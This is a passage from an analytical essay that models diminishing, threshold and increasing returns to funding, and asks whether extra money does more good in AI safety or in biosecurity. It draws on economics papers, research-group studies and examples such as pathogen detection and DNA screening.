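| All cancers, publications | 3.5-fold | 1.2-fold | 0.1 |
| All cancers, trials | 14-fold | 4.8-fold | 0.6 |
| Breast cancer, publications | 5.9-fold | 8.2-fold | 1.2 |
| Breast cancer, trials | 16-fold | 23-fold | 1.1 |
| Heart disease, publications | 5.1-fold | 5.3-fold | 1.0 |
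| Heart disease, trials | 24-fold | 25-fold | 1.0 |

Four of the six figures are close to 1, but this gives only limited support for logarithmic returns, because the method gives an η of 1 whenever output stays flat while effort grows, even if the research had no effect. For instance, if most of the fall in heart deaths came from people giving up smoking, the heart disease rows would be little evidence about returns to research. The cancer rows also don't show that productivity rose until the mid-1980s and then fell.

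The exponent for new drugs depends on when the data end. Between 1970 and 2007, research effort rose about ninefold and approvals per unit of effort fell 11-fold, which implies an η of 1.1. Productivity then recovered, and the growth rates for the whole period imply an η of only 0.6. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Science* reports that drugs approved per inflation-adjusted dollar of research fell roughly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010. It adds that new drugs have had fewer eligible patients each during the recovery since then. The higher exponent may therefore be more accurate if returns are measured in health rather than approvals.

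*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) explains why better statistics may not settle the matter. In many fields, no measure of research effort fits the data much better than assuming that effort makes no difference. Researchers also have to decide whose effort to count. For computer chess, they could count only the people working on the leading programs or everyone working on game-playing software, and in a new field the narrow count can grow much faster. In the cancer rows, counting only trials instead of all publications raises η from 0.1 to 0.6.

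All of these figures describe growth over decades. When effort increases suddenly, people can also get in each other's way or duplicate work. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) conservatively estimates that 100 times the research effort in one year would make that year's progress about 30 times faster. Progress would then be proportional to effort to the power 0.74, so η for the year's effort is about 0.26. Erdil and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found fairly strong diminishing returns to research inputs, which they link to the difficulty of working in parallel. Neither result covers a whole field's spending over many years.

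Some newer estimates concern the size of returns, not how fast they fall. *May 2025 Updates* (Clancy 2025) reports an estimate that 1% more government research funding raises productivity by 0.024% after five years. It also puts annual social returns, which include gains to people other than the funder, at 140–210% for government research outside defence, about 55% for private research and about 25% for defence research. These estimates can't show whether η is 0.5 or 1.5, but they suggest that c can differ several-fold between kinds of research, while the break-even formula assumes that c is the same for all of them.

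Most of these long-run estimates fall between 0.5 and 1.2, though they come from medicine, crops and the wider economy. Across that range, a risk ratio of 10 gives a break-even gap of about 7 to 100, so AI safety stays ahead at a gap of 5.4. At Cotra's lowest risk ratio, biosecurity moves ahead only if the estimate is near 1.2.

### How economists model safety spending

Economists who ask how much a society should spend on existential safety need a formula that links spending to risk. Each formula implies a value of η, and these values vary widely.

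Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that spending can avert a share φ of the initial risk δ₀, and that the avertable part shrinks exponentially:

risk left = (1 − φ) × δ₀ + φ × δ₀ × e^(−kx)

Here x is the share of GDP that goes to safety each year, and k is the effectiveness of the spending multiplied by the number of years it lasts. (Jones writes k as αN and uses η for something else, the percentage fall in risk when spending rises by 1%.) In the baseline case, the initial risk is 1%, half of it is avertable, and spending one year's GDP would remove half of the avertable part. With ten years to spend, k is about 6.9.

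Marginal value on this curve is proportional to e^(−kx), so η equals k × x and rises with spending. It is about 0.07 when safety receives 1% of GDP and 1.1 at 15.8%, the level Jones calculates as best in the baseline case. The $1.85 billion funders expect to give to AI safety in 2026 is only about 0.006% of US GDP, which puts η at about 0.0004. On Jones's curve, returns at today's level of spending are effectively linear, and no realistic spending gap could favour biosecurity if both fields had the same k.

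Unlike a logarithmic curve, a curve that starts out straight gives the first dollar a finite value. Jones ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, and in a third of them the best amount to spend was zero because the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. On average, the best amount was 8.1% of GDP, even with no value placed on future generations. But Jones chose the exponential form and guessed at the effectiveness of spending, assuming that spending one year's GDP would remove anywhere from 0% to 99% of the avertable risk. The results depend on the assumed shape of returns and are not evidence for it.

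Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, use a formula for the hazard rate, which is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time:

hazard = δ̄ × A^α × x^β

In their formula, A is the level of technology, x is the share of possible output that people consume, δ̄ is a constant, and β is above 1. People spend the remaining share, s = 1 − x, on safety or give it up by forgoing risky technologies. The marginal value of safety is then proportional to (1 − s)^(β−1), so η = (β − 1) × s ÷ (1 − s). If β is 2 and safety takes 1% of output, η is about 0.01. At that level of spending, β would have to be about 100 for η to reach 1, its value under logarithmic returns.

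An earlier draft that Aschenbrenner wrote alone in 2020 leads to nearly the opposite conclusion. In that draft, the hazard is proportional to H^(−β), where H is the amount of safety goods society produces. If H grows in proportion to spending, η is 1 + β, which is above 1 at every level of spending. For example, a β of 1 gives an η of 2 and a break-even gap of 3.2 for a risk ratio of 10. Aschenbrenner warned that an eventual catastrophe may be impossible to avert if returns to research diminish rapidly and the risk grows strongly with the scale of the economy.

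*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), by Growiec and Prettner, points out that the joint paper replaced safety goods with the share of output withheld from consumption. This one change lowers η from above 1 to almost 0. *Existential Risk and Growth Deep Dive 2*, a critical review of the 2020 draft, calls the draft's hazard formula "a vast simplification" but says it might be roughly right.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a single AI company that divides its computing between safety research, capability research and customers. Half of what the company learns about safety at its usual level of effort needs no dedicated computing, since staff learn it from models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of the computing given to safety research. Doubling safety's share of computing from 5% to 10% therefore speeds up learning about safety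 by only about a fifth.

Gan assumed a square-root relationship for knowledge, which implies an η of 0.5, and did not estimate it from data. Each addition to knowledge cuts the remaining hazard by a percentage, so η is higher for the hazard than for knowledge. At a 5% share, η for the hazard rises from 0.5 at the start of Gan's 18-month scenario to about 0.9 at the end, which is close to logarithmic.

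### Why the exponent may differ between fields

If AI safety and biosecurity have different exponents, no single break-even gap applies, and each field needs its own estimate of ε. The reasons for expecting different exponents are mostly conjecture.

AI safety can turn money into computing and AI labour more easily than most fields. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that returns to AI researchers might diminish more slowly than returns to human ones, because later human recruits may be less able than the first, while an extra copy of an AI system is as good as the original. If so, η would be lower for safety research that AI can do, and AI safety could still have the higher marginal value at a wider spending gap. Biosecurity also has work of this kind, such as designing vaccines on a computer, but it has to test many of the results in laboratories.

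This advantage is limited because, according to the same work, thinking is only part of research, and extra AI labour becomes less useful if physical experiments don't keep pace. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) discusses similar bottlenecks that could hold back AI research itself, such as a shortage of people with good research judgement or of computing for experiments. It also reports that past progress in AI software follows the pattern of farming and chips, where each further percentage gain takes more effort unless something else, such as help from AI, makes up for it. The paper covers research on AI capabilities, and safety research may run into different limits.

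A shortage of senior staff could make returns diminish faster. *Is Science Slowing Down?*, a 2018 post on the blog Slate Star Codex, gives an extreme version as one of several possible explanations, in which only the best researchers make progress and they are already in the field. Five brilliant researchers and 500,000 competent ones would then achieve no more than five brilliant and five competent. If this were true of AI safety, funding more junior staff would achieve almost nothing.

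A milder shortage doesn't have to change η. Suppose useful effort grows only with the square root of money, because each new team needs some of a few senior people's time, and the risk removed grows with the logarithm of useful effort. The logarithm of a number's square root is half the logarithm of the number, so returns to money are still logarithmic, with half the tractability. A user who lowers ε because senior staff are scarce may therefore have no reason to raise η as well. That is necessary only when money can't even partly replace the missing people.

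Stockpiles of protective equipment are the clearest case for near-linear returns because the cost per mask is steady. In the running example, a $100 million grant removes more risk through AI safety (0.36 percentage points) than through biosecurity (0.22) if both have logarithmic returns. If biosecurity's returns are instead linear from its present level, the same grant removes 0.40 points there, more than through AI safety. The first dollar still does equal good in both fields, so the difference comes entirely from later dollars.

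Returns could not stay linear at that rate beyond $500 million, which would remove the entire 2% risk. The benefit per mask could also fall even if the price stayed constant. The first masks would presumably go to people who keep power, water and food supplies running, and a mask for someone who can stay at home would reduce the risk less.

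## When a field needs a critical mass of funding

Some work achieves nothing until it is finished. For example, a campaign that falls one vote short leaves the old law in place. In Cotton-Barratt's threshold model, a problem is solved once spending reaches an amount D. The model gives logarithmic returns only if people are very unsure about D. If they have a better idea of D, the curve is different, and the tie in the running example can become a large advantage for one field or the other.

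### When people know the threshold

Suppose it will take $150 million to eliminate the 2% biological risk, and biosecurity has $50 million. Another $50 million achieves nothing by itself, but another $100 million reduces risk by 2 percentage points. The same $100 million grant to AI safety reduces risk by 0.36 points on the logarithmic curve. A single extra dollar therefore reduces risk more in AI safety, even though a $100 million grant reduces it more than five times as much in biosecurity.

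*Concave and convex altruism*, an EA Forum essay, describes a valley that a funder must cross before extra money has any effect. A funder who always gives the next dollar wherever it does the most good will never enter the valley, even if the best opportunity lies on the far side. For such cases, the essay suggests that the funder estimate how much money would give each project a good chance of its best realistic outcome. The funder would then multiply the value of that outcome by the chance of reaching it, divide by the money required, and choose the project with the highest result among those that fit the budget.

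Small donors have a harder time reaching a critical mass. If ten of them have $10 million each and the field needs all of it, each gift is worth making only if the other nine also give. Some fundraising platforms deal with this by holding pledges and returning them if the total falls short.

Donors rarely know how much others will give, so a single dollar has some expected value even when D is known. Suppose other people's total is equally likely to end up anywhere between $100 million and $200 million. Each further $1 million then has a 1% chance of carrying the total past $150 million. With a 2% risk at stake, that $1 million reduces expected risk by 0.02 percentage points, five times as much as it would in either field in the tied example.

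### When the threshold is uncertain

If people are unsure about D, the value of the next dollar depends on how likely it is to be the one that reaches D:

marginal value = r × f(S)

Here f(S) is the probability density of the threshold D at current spending S, or the chance per dollar that the threshold lies just above current spending. Tractability ε is S × f(S). If D is equally likely to fall in any order of magnitude, f(S) is proportional to 1/S and returns are logarithmic, as in the box model. A narrower distribution for D gives an S-shaped returns curve that is steepest where D is most likely to lie.

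A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of D follows a bell curve, is a convenient way to describe such a belief because it needs only a median, m, and a spread, σ. With σ = 1, D has about a two-thirds chance of being within a factor of 2.7 of the median. People can estimate the cost of a railway or a cruise ship with roughly that accuracy. Moorhouse contrasts these projects with Fermat's last theorem, since Fermat could not have known whether a proof would take six months or three centuries. With σ = 3, the factor rises from 2.7 to 20. This belief just passes Cotton-Barratt's test for being very unsure, because no tenfold range has more than a 30% chance of containing D.

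The density is

f(S) = e^(−z²/2) ÷ (S × σ × √(2π)), where z = ln(S/m) ÷ σ

In the running example, r/S is the same for both fields, so if σ is also the same, only the term e^(−z²/2) differs. Suppose both medians are $1 billion and σ is 1. AI safety, with $500 million, has a z of −0.69, and biosecurity, with $50 million, has a z of −3.0. The terms are 0.79 and 0.011, so an additional dollar for AI safety does about 70 times as much good as one for biosecurity.

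The next table changes only the beliefs about D. The risks and the spending stay the same throughout.

| Median D, AI | Median D, biosecurity | σ | Points of risk removed by $1 million, AI | Same, biosecurity | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $1 billion | 1 | 0.013 | 0.00018 | AI safety, by 70 |
| $1 billion | $1 billion | 2 | 0.0075 | 0.0026 | AI safety, by 2.9 |
| $1 billion | $1 billion | 3 | 0.0052 | 0.0032 | AI safety, by 1.6 |
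| $10 billion | $1 billion | 1 | 0.00018 | 0.00018 | Neither |
| $10 billion | $100 million | 1 | 0.00018 | 0.013 | Biosecurity, by 70 |

The comparison therefore depends on how far each field has come towards its own threshold, not on spending alone. In the row with the tie, both fields have 5% of the median amount needed. In the last row, biosecurity has 50% of what it probably needs and AI safety has 5%.

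A user should be suspicious of the factor of 70, because it relies on near-certainty that $50 million would not be enough for biosecurity. A lognormal with a median of $1 billion and σ = 1 gives only about a 1 in 700 chance that $50 million would be enough, and few people know the cost of preventing a catastrophe that well. Raising σ from 1 to 3 makes the next biosecurity dollar 18 times as valuable, because a threshold close to $50 million becomes far more plausible. It also makes the next AI dollar less than half as valuable, because less of the probability lies close to $500 million.

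Wide uncertainty also shortens the early part of the S-curve, where marginal value rises with spending. That part ends when spending reaches m × e^(−σ²). With a median m of $1 billion, this is about $370 million if σ is 1 but only about $120,000 if σ is 3. Someone who is very unsure about D can therefore believe there is a threshold and still expect diminishing returns at any budget a real field would have.

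The table uses beliefs from before any work began. Since neither problem is solved, a user could also rule out every D below present spending, which raises AI safety's lead from 70-fold to about 90-fold in the first row and from 1.6-fold to 2.3-fold in the third. Counting future spending has a larger effect. In the earlier example, total spending reaches $5 billion for AI safety and $200 million for biosecurity by the time transformative AI arrives. With both medians at $1 billion and σ = 1, AI safety's total is then five times the median and biosecurity's is one-fifth of it, and the 70-fold lead for AI safety becomes a 2.5-fold lead for biosecurity.

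Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026) derives an S-shaped curve in another way. In its model, each unit of effort shifts the log-odds of success by the same amount, so effort raises the chance of success most when that chance is near 50%. If the chance is p, the gain is proportional to p × (1 − p). This formula gives 0.25 if p is known to be 50%. If p is equally likely to be 5% or 95%, the average is only about 0.05, although the overall chance of success is still 50%. So people who think alignment is either almost hopeless or almost bound to work out should expect less from extra effort than their overall odds suggest. Forethought cautions that the effect of a unit of effort on the log-odds varies enormously between problems, so the model cannot rank AI safety against biosecurity without an estimate of that effect for each.

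### Grants that cross the steep part

A large grant to a field below its threshold does more good per dollar than a small one. With both medians at $1 billion and σ = 1, the most efficient grant to biosecurity is about $600 million. It removes about 0.66 percentage points of risk, and each dollar does, on average, six times as much good as the first dollar would alone. The same grant to AI safety removes 5.9 points, so AI safety still does more good, but by a factor of nine instead of 70.

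A funder can also avoid a threshold that affects only part of a field. Suppose ordinary projects can address four fifths of the biological risk, with logarithmic returns and an ε of 0.1, and the rest needs one expensive programme that is far from funded. The next dollar should go to the ordinary projects, where it does 80% as much good as it would if such projects could address all of the risk. A critical mass matters much more when every useful project depends on the same unfunded programme.

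### Where a minimum scale is plausible

The search for a COVID vaccine shows what a funding threshold looks like when people understand the task. Cotton-Barratt remarked that a second million dollars would have achieved almost nothing. In the United States alone, one federal agency awarded more than $10 billion to develop these vaccines, according to *Global COVID-19 Vaccine Inequity*. A logarithmic curve suits someone who knows nothing about a problem's structure, so it doesn't suit this case, where people knew a lot.

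Pathogen detection also has a minimum scale, but the threshold is less sharp. The Nucleic Acid Observatory, a project to spot new pathogens early, is especially worried about a "stealth" pathogen that spreads without distinctive symptoms and causes serious harm only later. One way to find such a pathogen is to sequence all the genetic material in wastewater. SecureBio's *Our Research on Wastewater Sequencing Sensitivity Now in The Lancet Microbe* describes how to work out the cost. The researchers estimate what fraction of the sequenced fragments would come from a pathogen when 1% of people are infected, then use that to estimate how much sequencing reliable detection would take.

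Suppose the system must detect a fixed number of these fragments before it raises an alarm. With half the sequencing, about twice as many people must be infected first, so the alarm comes about a week later if infections double every week. Once someone has paid for sampling sites, software and staff, each doubling of the sequencing budget adds about one more week of warning, which is a logarithmic return. The benefit still has a threshold, because a warning is worth little if most people already have the disease.

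The cost of an adequate system is uncertain and falling. The Institute for Progress says sequencing is getting cheaper by orders of magnitude, but using it at scale requires many biological samples and sustained funding. RAND's *Strategies to Improve Detection of Novel Pandemic Pathogens* models three designs, based on patients' symptoms, wearable devices and environmental samples. It finds that investment is limited partly because decision-makers don't know what performance they would get for their money. A wide σ is more reasonable for them than a narrow one.

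Stockpiles can have many small thresholds. If a water plant needs 40 of its 50 operators to keep running, masks for only 20 may not be enough. But a funder can equip one plant fully before moving to the next. If there are 1,000 similar plants, the returns for the whole programme rise in steps so small that they look almost like a straight line.

A field most clearly needs a critical mass of funding when it has no organisation able to take the money. *A cause can be too neglected* (saulius, 2020) gives the examples of fish used as bait and rodents fed to pet snakes. Anyone starting work on such a cause has to build knowledge from scratch, found an organisation staffed by beginners, and persuade people to care about a problem they have never heard of. Skills from neighbouring fields can reduce these difficulties, and saulius considers the difficulties only a minor argument against new causes,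 because early work also reveals whether a cause is promising.

In an interview quoted under the post, the philosopher William MacAskill said that returns to a new cause follow an S-shaped curve, because people at first don't know what to do. His example was war between great powers, and he thought AI work had already passed this early stage. That is a reason to favour AI safety over a cause nobody works on, but hardly a reason to favour it over biosecurity, which also has working organisations.

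### Evidence from research groups

The best-known measurements of critical mass concern groups of academics. Kenna and Berche (2010), in *Critical mass and the dependency of research quality on group size*, model a group's strength as the sum of what its members achieve alone, plus a bonus for each pair who work together. A group of N people has N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so strength grows faster than headcount. Beyond some size, which varies by subject, people can no longer work with all their colleagues and the group splits into smaller ones.

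Kenna and Berche tested the model on the UK's 2008 Research Assessment Exercise, in which expert panels graded the research that each university submitted in each subject. They turned the grades into a quality score and plotted it against group size, meaning the number of researchers a university submitted in one subject. In most subjects, quality rose with size up to a breakpoint, then rose more slowly or levelled off. They defined critical mass as half the breakpoint. Among groups above critical mass, an extra researcher adds more to a medium-sized group than to a large one.

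Critical mass was about 6 people in applied mathematics, 10 in biology, 13 in physics and 20 in medical sciences, but 2 or fewer in pure mathematics. Computer science had three candidate values, at about 6, 16 and 25, which Kenna and Berche took as a sign that the subject is several disciplines with different ways of working. The model accounts for 74% of the variation in quality in applied mathematics, but only 28% in medical sciences.

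Groups below these sizes can still do good work. In *Academic research groups*, Berche, Holovatch and colleagues (2015) say outright that no threshold rules this out and that the change at critical mass is "barely noticeable". The 2010 paper describes smaller groups as vulnerable to extinction, but its British data come from a single assessment, so they don't follow groups over time.

The breakpoint may be an artefact of the grading scale. In an NZ Herald article about a companion paper from the same year, the physicist Shaun Hendy argued that assessors can't give anything above the top grade. If the best groups are already near it, their scores will flatten even if their research keeps improving. He found no such flattening in patents, where networks of tens of thousands of inventors were more productive than networks of thousands.

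Studies of smaller units, such as labs and teams, find diminishing returns without an early threshold. Cook, Grange and Eyre-Walker (2015), in *Research groups*, surveyed 398 heads of UK biology labs, which averaged about seven people. Doubling a lab's size raised its output of papers by only about half. Each extra member added roughly two papers over five years regardless of lab size, and returns diminished because the head contributed much more than anyone else. Citations per paper barely depended on lab size. *Faster alone vs. further together* (2026) found that, across about 1.5 million papers responding to societal crises, a paper's impact rose roughly with the logarithm of its number of authors, though the rate differed between crises.

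Group size is a poor guide to the critical mass of a whole field. The bonus in Kenna and Berche's model comes from colleagues working together in one university, and the same 1,100 AI safety workers could form 80 well-sized groups or all work alone. A small physics group can also use the journals, training and methods of an old discipline, which a new field lacks. A quality score for papers also does not measure how much the research reduces a risk.

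Whole fields do change as they form, from separate clusters of co-authors to one large cluster that connects most of them. *Formation of Scientific Fields as a Universal Topological Transition* (Bettencourt and Kaiser, 2015) traced this change in nine fields. It happened at 18 authors in research on H5N1 influenza, 171 in quantum computing and 6,285 in sustainability science. *Network assembly of scientific communities of varying size and specificity* (2018) found the same pattern in many more fields, using over 189,000 articles.

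The range is so wide that AI safety's headcount is little help in judging whether the field has reached this point. Bettencourt and Kaiser also did not show that an extra researcher suddenly achieves more there. In their earlier work, the number of articles grew smoothly with the number of authors.

### Early money that draws in later money

A donation that leaves a field short of its threshold can still matter if it leads other people to give. Feng argues on the EA Forum that funding a little-known area may draw other donors' attention to it, while a gift to a well-funded area is less likely to change what others do. Cotton-Barratt thinks this effect can sometimes bring expected returns back to a roughly logarithmic curve.

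In the first row of the table, $1 million given directly to biosecurity removes 0.00018 percentage points of risk. Suppose $10 million spent on pilot projects raises the chance that a government will fund a $600 million programme by 10 percentage points. That programme would remove 0.66 points of risk, so the pilots remove an expected 0.066 points, or 0.0066 per $1 million. This is 37 times the effect of direct funding and about half the effect of $1 million spent on AI safety. To match AI safety, the pilots would have to raise the chance of government funding by about 19 percentage points.

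The calculation includes only money that would not have come otherwise. Governments were obviously going to spend far more than $2 million on COVID vaccines whatever the early work achieved, so an early donor could claim little credit for the later billions. A fair estimate also subtracts whatever the later money would have done elsewhere. If the $600 million came out of AI safety budgets, the world would lose 5.9 points of risk reduction to gain 0.66.

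### Signs of where a field stands

Nobody can observe D directly, but grantmakers can look for signs.

| What to check | Well below the threshold | Near it | Past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could take a grant | No organisation, or only newcomers | Working organisations that lack one costly piece | Many organisations with similar plans |
| What applicants would do with ten times the money | They can't say | Finish something specific, at a known price | More of the same |
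| What the last large increase bought | Plans, training and reports | Results that grew faster than spending | Results that grew more slowly than spending |
| What half a grant would buy | Nothing usable | A system still missing a vital part | A smaller version that works |

By these signs, AI safety is past the start-up stage, since one small grant round drew hundreds of applications. But a field can have plenty of organisations and still be far from solving its main problem. Nobody can credibly estimate what solving alignment would cost, so a σ of 3 or more is sensible for that estimate. For detection and stockpiling in biosecurity, a user can ask engineers and suppliers what a working system would cost instead of guessing a median.

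A field funded well below its threshold is easily confused with one whose problem has no solution, because neither has results. A costed plan that outside experts find believable is some evidence that more money would produce results. A field can also lose capacity it has already built. If experienced people leave nuclear security after the MacArthur Foundation's exit, a later funder may have to pay to train their replacements.

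## When returns increase with spending

Near a critical mass, each dollar achieves more than the last, but only over a short range of spending. Some work might have increasing returns over a much longer range because earlier spending makes the next dollar more productive. For such work, low spending would be a reason to expect less from an additional dollar.

### What could make returns increase

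Feng expects diminishing returns when the parts of a programme work independently, as with bed nets against malaria. Returns can increase when the parts affect one another. A single airport is of little use, for example, and a new one is more valuable if its planes can fly to many others. Economists call this a network effect. A technical standard can work the same way if each company that adopts it makes it more useful to the rest.

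Learning by doing is the best-measured mechanism for increasing returns. *Wright meets Markowitz* (Way, Lafond and colleagues, 2017) expresses the experience curve as Wright's law, in which unit cost is proportional to z^(−α), where z is the number of units made so far. For most products that researchers have studied, unit cost falls by between 5% and 40% each time z doubles. A commonly cited figure is 20%, which makes α about 1/3. According to *Limits to green growth and the dynamics of innovation* (2019), the 20% figure goes back to a 1936 study of aircraft production.

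Summing the cost of every unit gives total spending S proportional to z^(1−α), so output z is proportional to S^(1/(1−α)). If α is 1/3, output grows as S^1.5, and doubling the budget buys 2.8 times as many units. Experience curves gave diminishing returns earlier because the benefit was the fall in cost. Here the benefit is the number of units, assuming each unit reduces risk by the same amount.

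In the aircraft study, the cost of raw materials fell by only about 5% per doubling, and Way and colleagues note that minerals and fossil fuels have hardly become cheaper over the long run. Learning would therefore do little to lower the price of a mask if most of that price comes from materials.

Shared infrastructure keeps returns increasing only if each new piece makes the others more useful. *Concave and convex altruism* gives the example of a photographer who has to travel and set up before taking the first picture. The average cost per picture falls as the number grows, which is easy to mistake for a lasting increase in returns. But after the set-up each picture costs about the same, so returns are linear from then on.

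Suppose each person recruited to a field through paid outreach persuades one more to join. A recruiting budget of any size then brings in twice as many people as it pays for, so returns are still linear. Returns per dollar rise with spending only if recruiting gets cheaper as the field grows, perhaps because more people have heard of the field or because it has more mentors.

### One case from each field

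In AI safety, the case for increasing returns rests on training people. MATS, a programme for AI safety researchers, has trained 446 fellows. It reports in *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* that about 80% of its alumni now work in AI safety or security and around 10% have co-founded AI safety start-ups. Some of them can presumably hire or mentor the next group, so growth in the field could lead to further growth.

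*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* fits an exponential curve to the number of technical researchers, which rises by 21% a year. But there is no sign that recruits are getting cheaper. If each recruit made the next one cheaper, one would expect headcount to grow faster than funding. Instead, Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants more than doubled between 2024 and 2025, growing much faster than the headcount trend. This comparison is crude, because the grants come from one funder and will pay some salaries in later years.

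A training programme's returns will not keep increasing for long if it trains more people than the field can hire, and there is evidence of such a limit. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. Its account, quoted in *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital*, describes a bottleneck that makes hiring extremely selective and keeps promising candidates out.

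DNA screening is the biosecurity example of increasing returns. Companies that make DNA to order can check each order for dangerous sequences and verify who the customer is. The Institute for Progress guide *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026) models an attacker who looks for a supplier that doesn't screen. In the model, raising the share of suppliers that screen from 10% to 20% adds almost no protection, because the attacker can easily go elsewhere. Protection increases quickly once coverage passes 50–60%, and the guide sets a target of 80%.

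Suppose an attacker tries three suppliers at random, and every supplier that screens orders blocks the attacker's. The chance that all three block the order is the cube of coverage, the share of suppliers that screen. Raising coverage from 10% to 20% adds 0.7 percentage points to that chance, while raising it from 80% to 90% adds 22 points.

This case rests on a model, not on observed attacks, and staff of a foundation that funds such work wrote the guide. In The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, a DNA provider goes further and argues that one provider's failure can undermine everyone else's work. If so, most of the benefit comes from adding the last few providers. IFP thinks partial coverage works better than this implies, as long as attackers can't tell which providers screen. Both views are about returns to coverage, but returns to spending also depend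 on the cost of bringing in each additional provider. The last ones may be the hardest to persuade unless a law covers them all at once.

In nuclear risk reduction, spending on the inspection system behind arms-control treaties plausibly has increasing returns. Once states have trained inspectors, equipped laboratories and agreed on methods for one treaty, a second treaty could use them at little extra cost. Each state that accepts inspection might also make it easier for a rival to accept. There appears to be no published estimate of either effect.

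### The calculation with a rising curve

Suppose both fields share the curve g = (S/C)^1.5, where C is the cost of removing the whole risk. The slope of this curve gives

marginal value = r × 1.5 × S^0.5 ÷ C^1.5

In the running example, AI safety addresses ten times as much risk as biosecurity and receives ten times the spending. If C is the same for both fields, a dollar spent on AI safety does 10 × √10, or about 32, times as much good as a dollar spent on biosecurity. If ε is 0.1 for AI safety, another $1 million removes 0.004 percentage points of risk there and about 0.00013 percentage points in biosecurity.

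The returns exponent η is −0.5 on this curve, so biosecurity's smaller budget makes its next dollar less valuable. Halving biosecurity's spending from $50 million to $25 million would increase AI safety's lead from 32-fold to 45-fold. The break-even gap is 0.01, so biosecurity would need a hundred times as much money as AI safety for the next dollar to do equal good in both.

This comparison assumes that the two problems cost the same to solve. If the biological problem instead costs a tenth as much, in proportion to its risk, then its C is a tenth of AI's, and $50 million takes biosecurity as far along its curve as $500 million takes AI safety. Tractability on this curve is 1.5 times the share of the risk already removed. That share is now the same in both fields, so changing C alone eliminates the 32-fold lead and restores the tie.

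The result is sensitive to C, the cost of solving each problem. If the AI problem costs 3 times as much to solve as the biological one, AI safety leads by a factor of 6. If it costs 30 times as much, biosecurity leads by a factor of 5. A user therefore has to estimate the two costs separately. The risk figures are little help, because a worldwide network for detecting pathogens would cost about the same whether the chance of catastrophe was 2% or 20%. Cotra's view that straightforward projects could solve much of the biological problem suggests that its C is fairly low.

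### Why firms leave this range and donors may not

An argument on the EA Forum starts from why economists usually expect competing firms to operate where returns are constant or diminishing. A firm with increasing returns can lower its cost per unit by expanding, then undercut its competitors and take their customers. It keeps growing until returns stop increasing. The exceptions are natural monopolies, such as water supply, where one firm can serve the whole market more cheaply than several could.

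Charities may face no such pressure. A research institute with increasing returns would have to discover that it had them, then persuade donors to pay for an expansion whose early dollars achieve little. Many donors don't compare charities closely enough to respond. A field could therefore stay small for years in the range where more money would do the most good, so a small budget isn't enough to conclude that returns are diminishing.

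The researcher Carl Shulman replied with several reasons to expect diminishing returns anyway. One is that effects have limits. In special circumstances, $100 might save a life, but a trillion dollars can't save lives at that price, because that would be 10 billion people. Likewise, the chance of extinction can't fall below zero. Shulman also pointed to the variation in difficulty behind Cotton-Barratt's logarithmic curve and the variation in cost-effectiveness between projects. If funders choose the most cost-effective projects first, returns across the field diminish even if some projects have increasing returns.

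The limit on risk reduction restricts how long returns can keep increasing. With ε at 0.1, the rising curve removes all AI risk once total spending reaches about $3 billion, six times the spending in the running example. Funders expect to give AI safety $1.85 billion in 2026 alone. If both figures are right, returns must start to diminish soon. But the limit doesn't show that they are diminishing now, and in a field with a much lower ε, returns could keep increasing up to a much higher level of spending.

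The objection that funders take the cheapest options first is weaker when the options affect one another. A funder can rank mask stockpiles by cost and work down the list, but can't do that with DNA screening if each supplier that joins makes the others' screening more effective. The person who made the original argument added that research can be a large upfront cost. Someone has to pay to find the best health charities before anyone can give to them, so the first life saved is expensive and later ones are cheaper.

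Shulman granted that growing movements have some compounding returns. Donors also differ less from firms in AI safety than elsewhere, since Coefficient Giving supplied about 72% of the field's philanthropic funding in 2025. A funder that large can choose to pay for an expansion, much as a firm does.

### Comparing blocks of funding

When returns increase with spending, the value of the next dollar is a poor guide to the value of a whole budget. The table shows the total risk reduction from a $100 million budget in an example with two new fields, each addressing a 2% risk. Spending $100 million on either field would reduce its risk by 0.8 percentage points. The last column has the same starting point but diminishing returns, with an η of 0.5.

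| Split of the budget | Points removed if g grows as S^1.5 | Points removed if g grows as S^0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million and nothing | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| $75 million and $25 million | 0.62 | 1.09 |
| $50 million each | 0.57 | 1.13 |

The even split is the best choice when returns diminish and the worst when they increase. *Concave and convex altruism* credits Loren Fryxell with the following explanation. If one field has a higher marginal value, moving a dollar to it raises the total. With increasing returns, the move also widens the difference in marginal value, so moving the next dollar raises the total even more, and this continues until one field has all the money.

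The same result appears in wildlife management and epidemic control. *Modelling Sex Ratio and Numbers for Translocation in Meta-Population Management* includes a proof that, under increasing returns, dividing resources equally is the worst strategy and giving everything to a single recipient is the best. *Quantifying optimal resource allocation strategies for controlling epidemics* (2023) models a budget divided between reducing transmission and speeding up recovery. If both have increasing returns, the best long-run plan in the model is to spend everything on one of them.

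The right comparison is between blocks of money that a funder could really commit. A block of size G removes

r × (g(S + G) − g(S))

In the version of the running example where the biological problem costs a tenth as much to solve, the first dollar does equal good in both fields. A $100 million block removes 0.42 points of risk if spent on AI safety and 0.56 if spent on biosecurity. Biosecurity gains more because the block triples its total spending, which makes the later dollars much more valuable when returns are increasing. On a logarithmic curve, the same tripling made the later dollars less valuable, so the block did more good in AI safety. The 91-to-9 split that was best on the logarithmic curve is now the worst, though only slightly worse than giving everything to AI safety.

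Funders can miss the best joint plan even if each chooses sensibly. Broi, in *Effective Altruism and Systemic Change*, imagines two agents who can each back an ordinary project or a systemic one, which has increasing returns at large scale. The ordinary project produces 0.6 units of good with one backer and 1 unit with two. The systemic project produces nothing with one backer and 2 units with two. An agent who considers only its own contribution will choose the ordinary project, since 0.6 is better than nothing. If both do so, they produce 1 unit instead of the 2 they would have produced if both had backed the systemic project. If they back different projects, they produce only 0.6.

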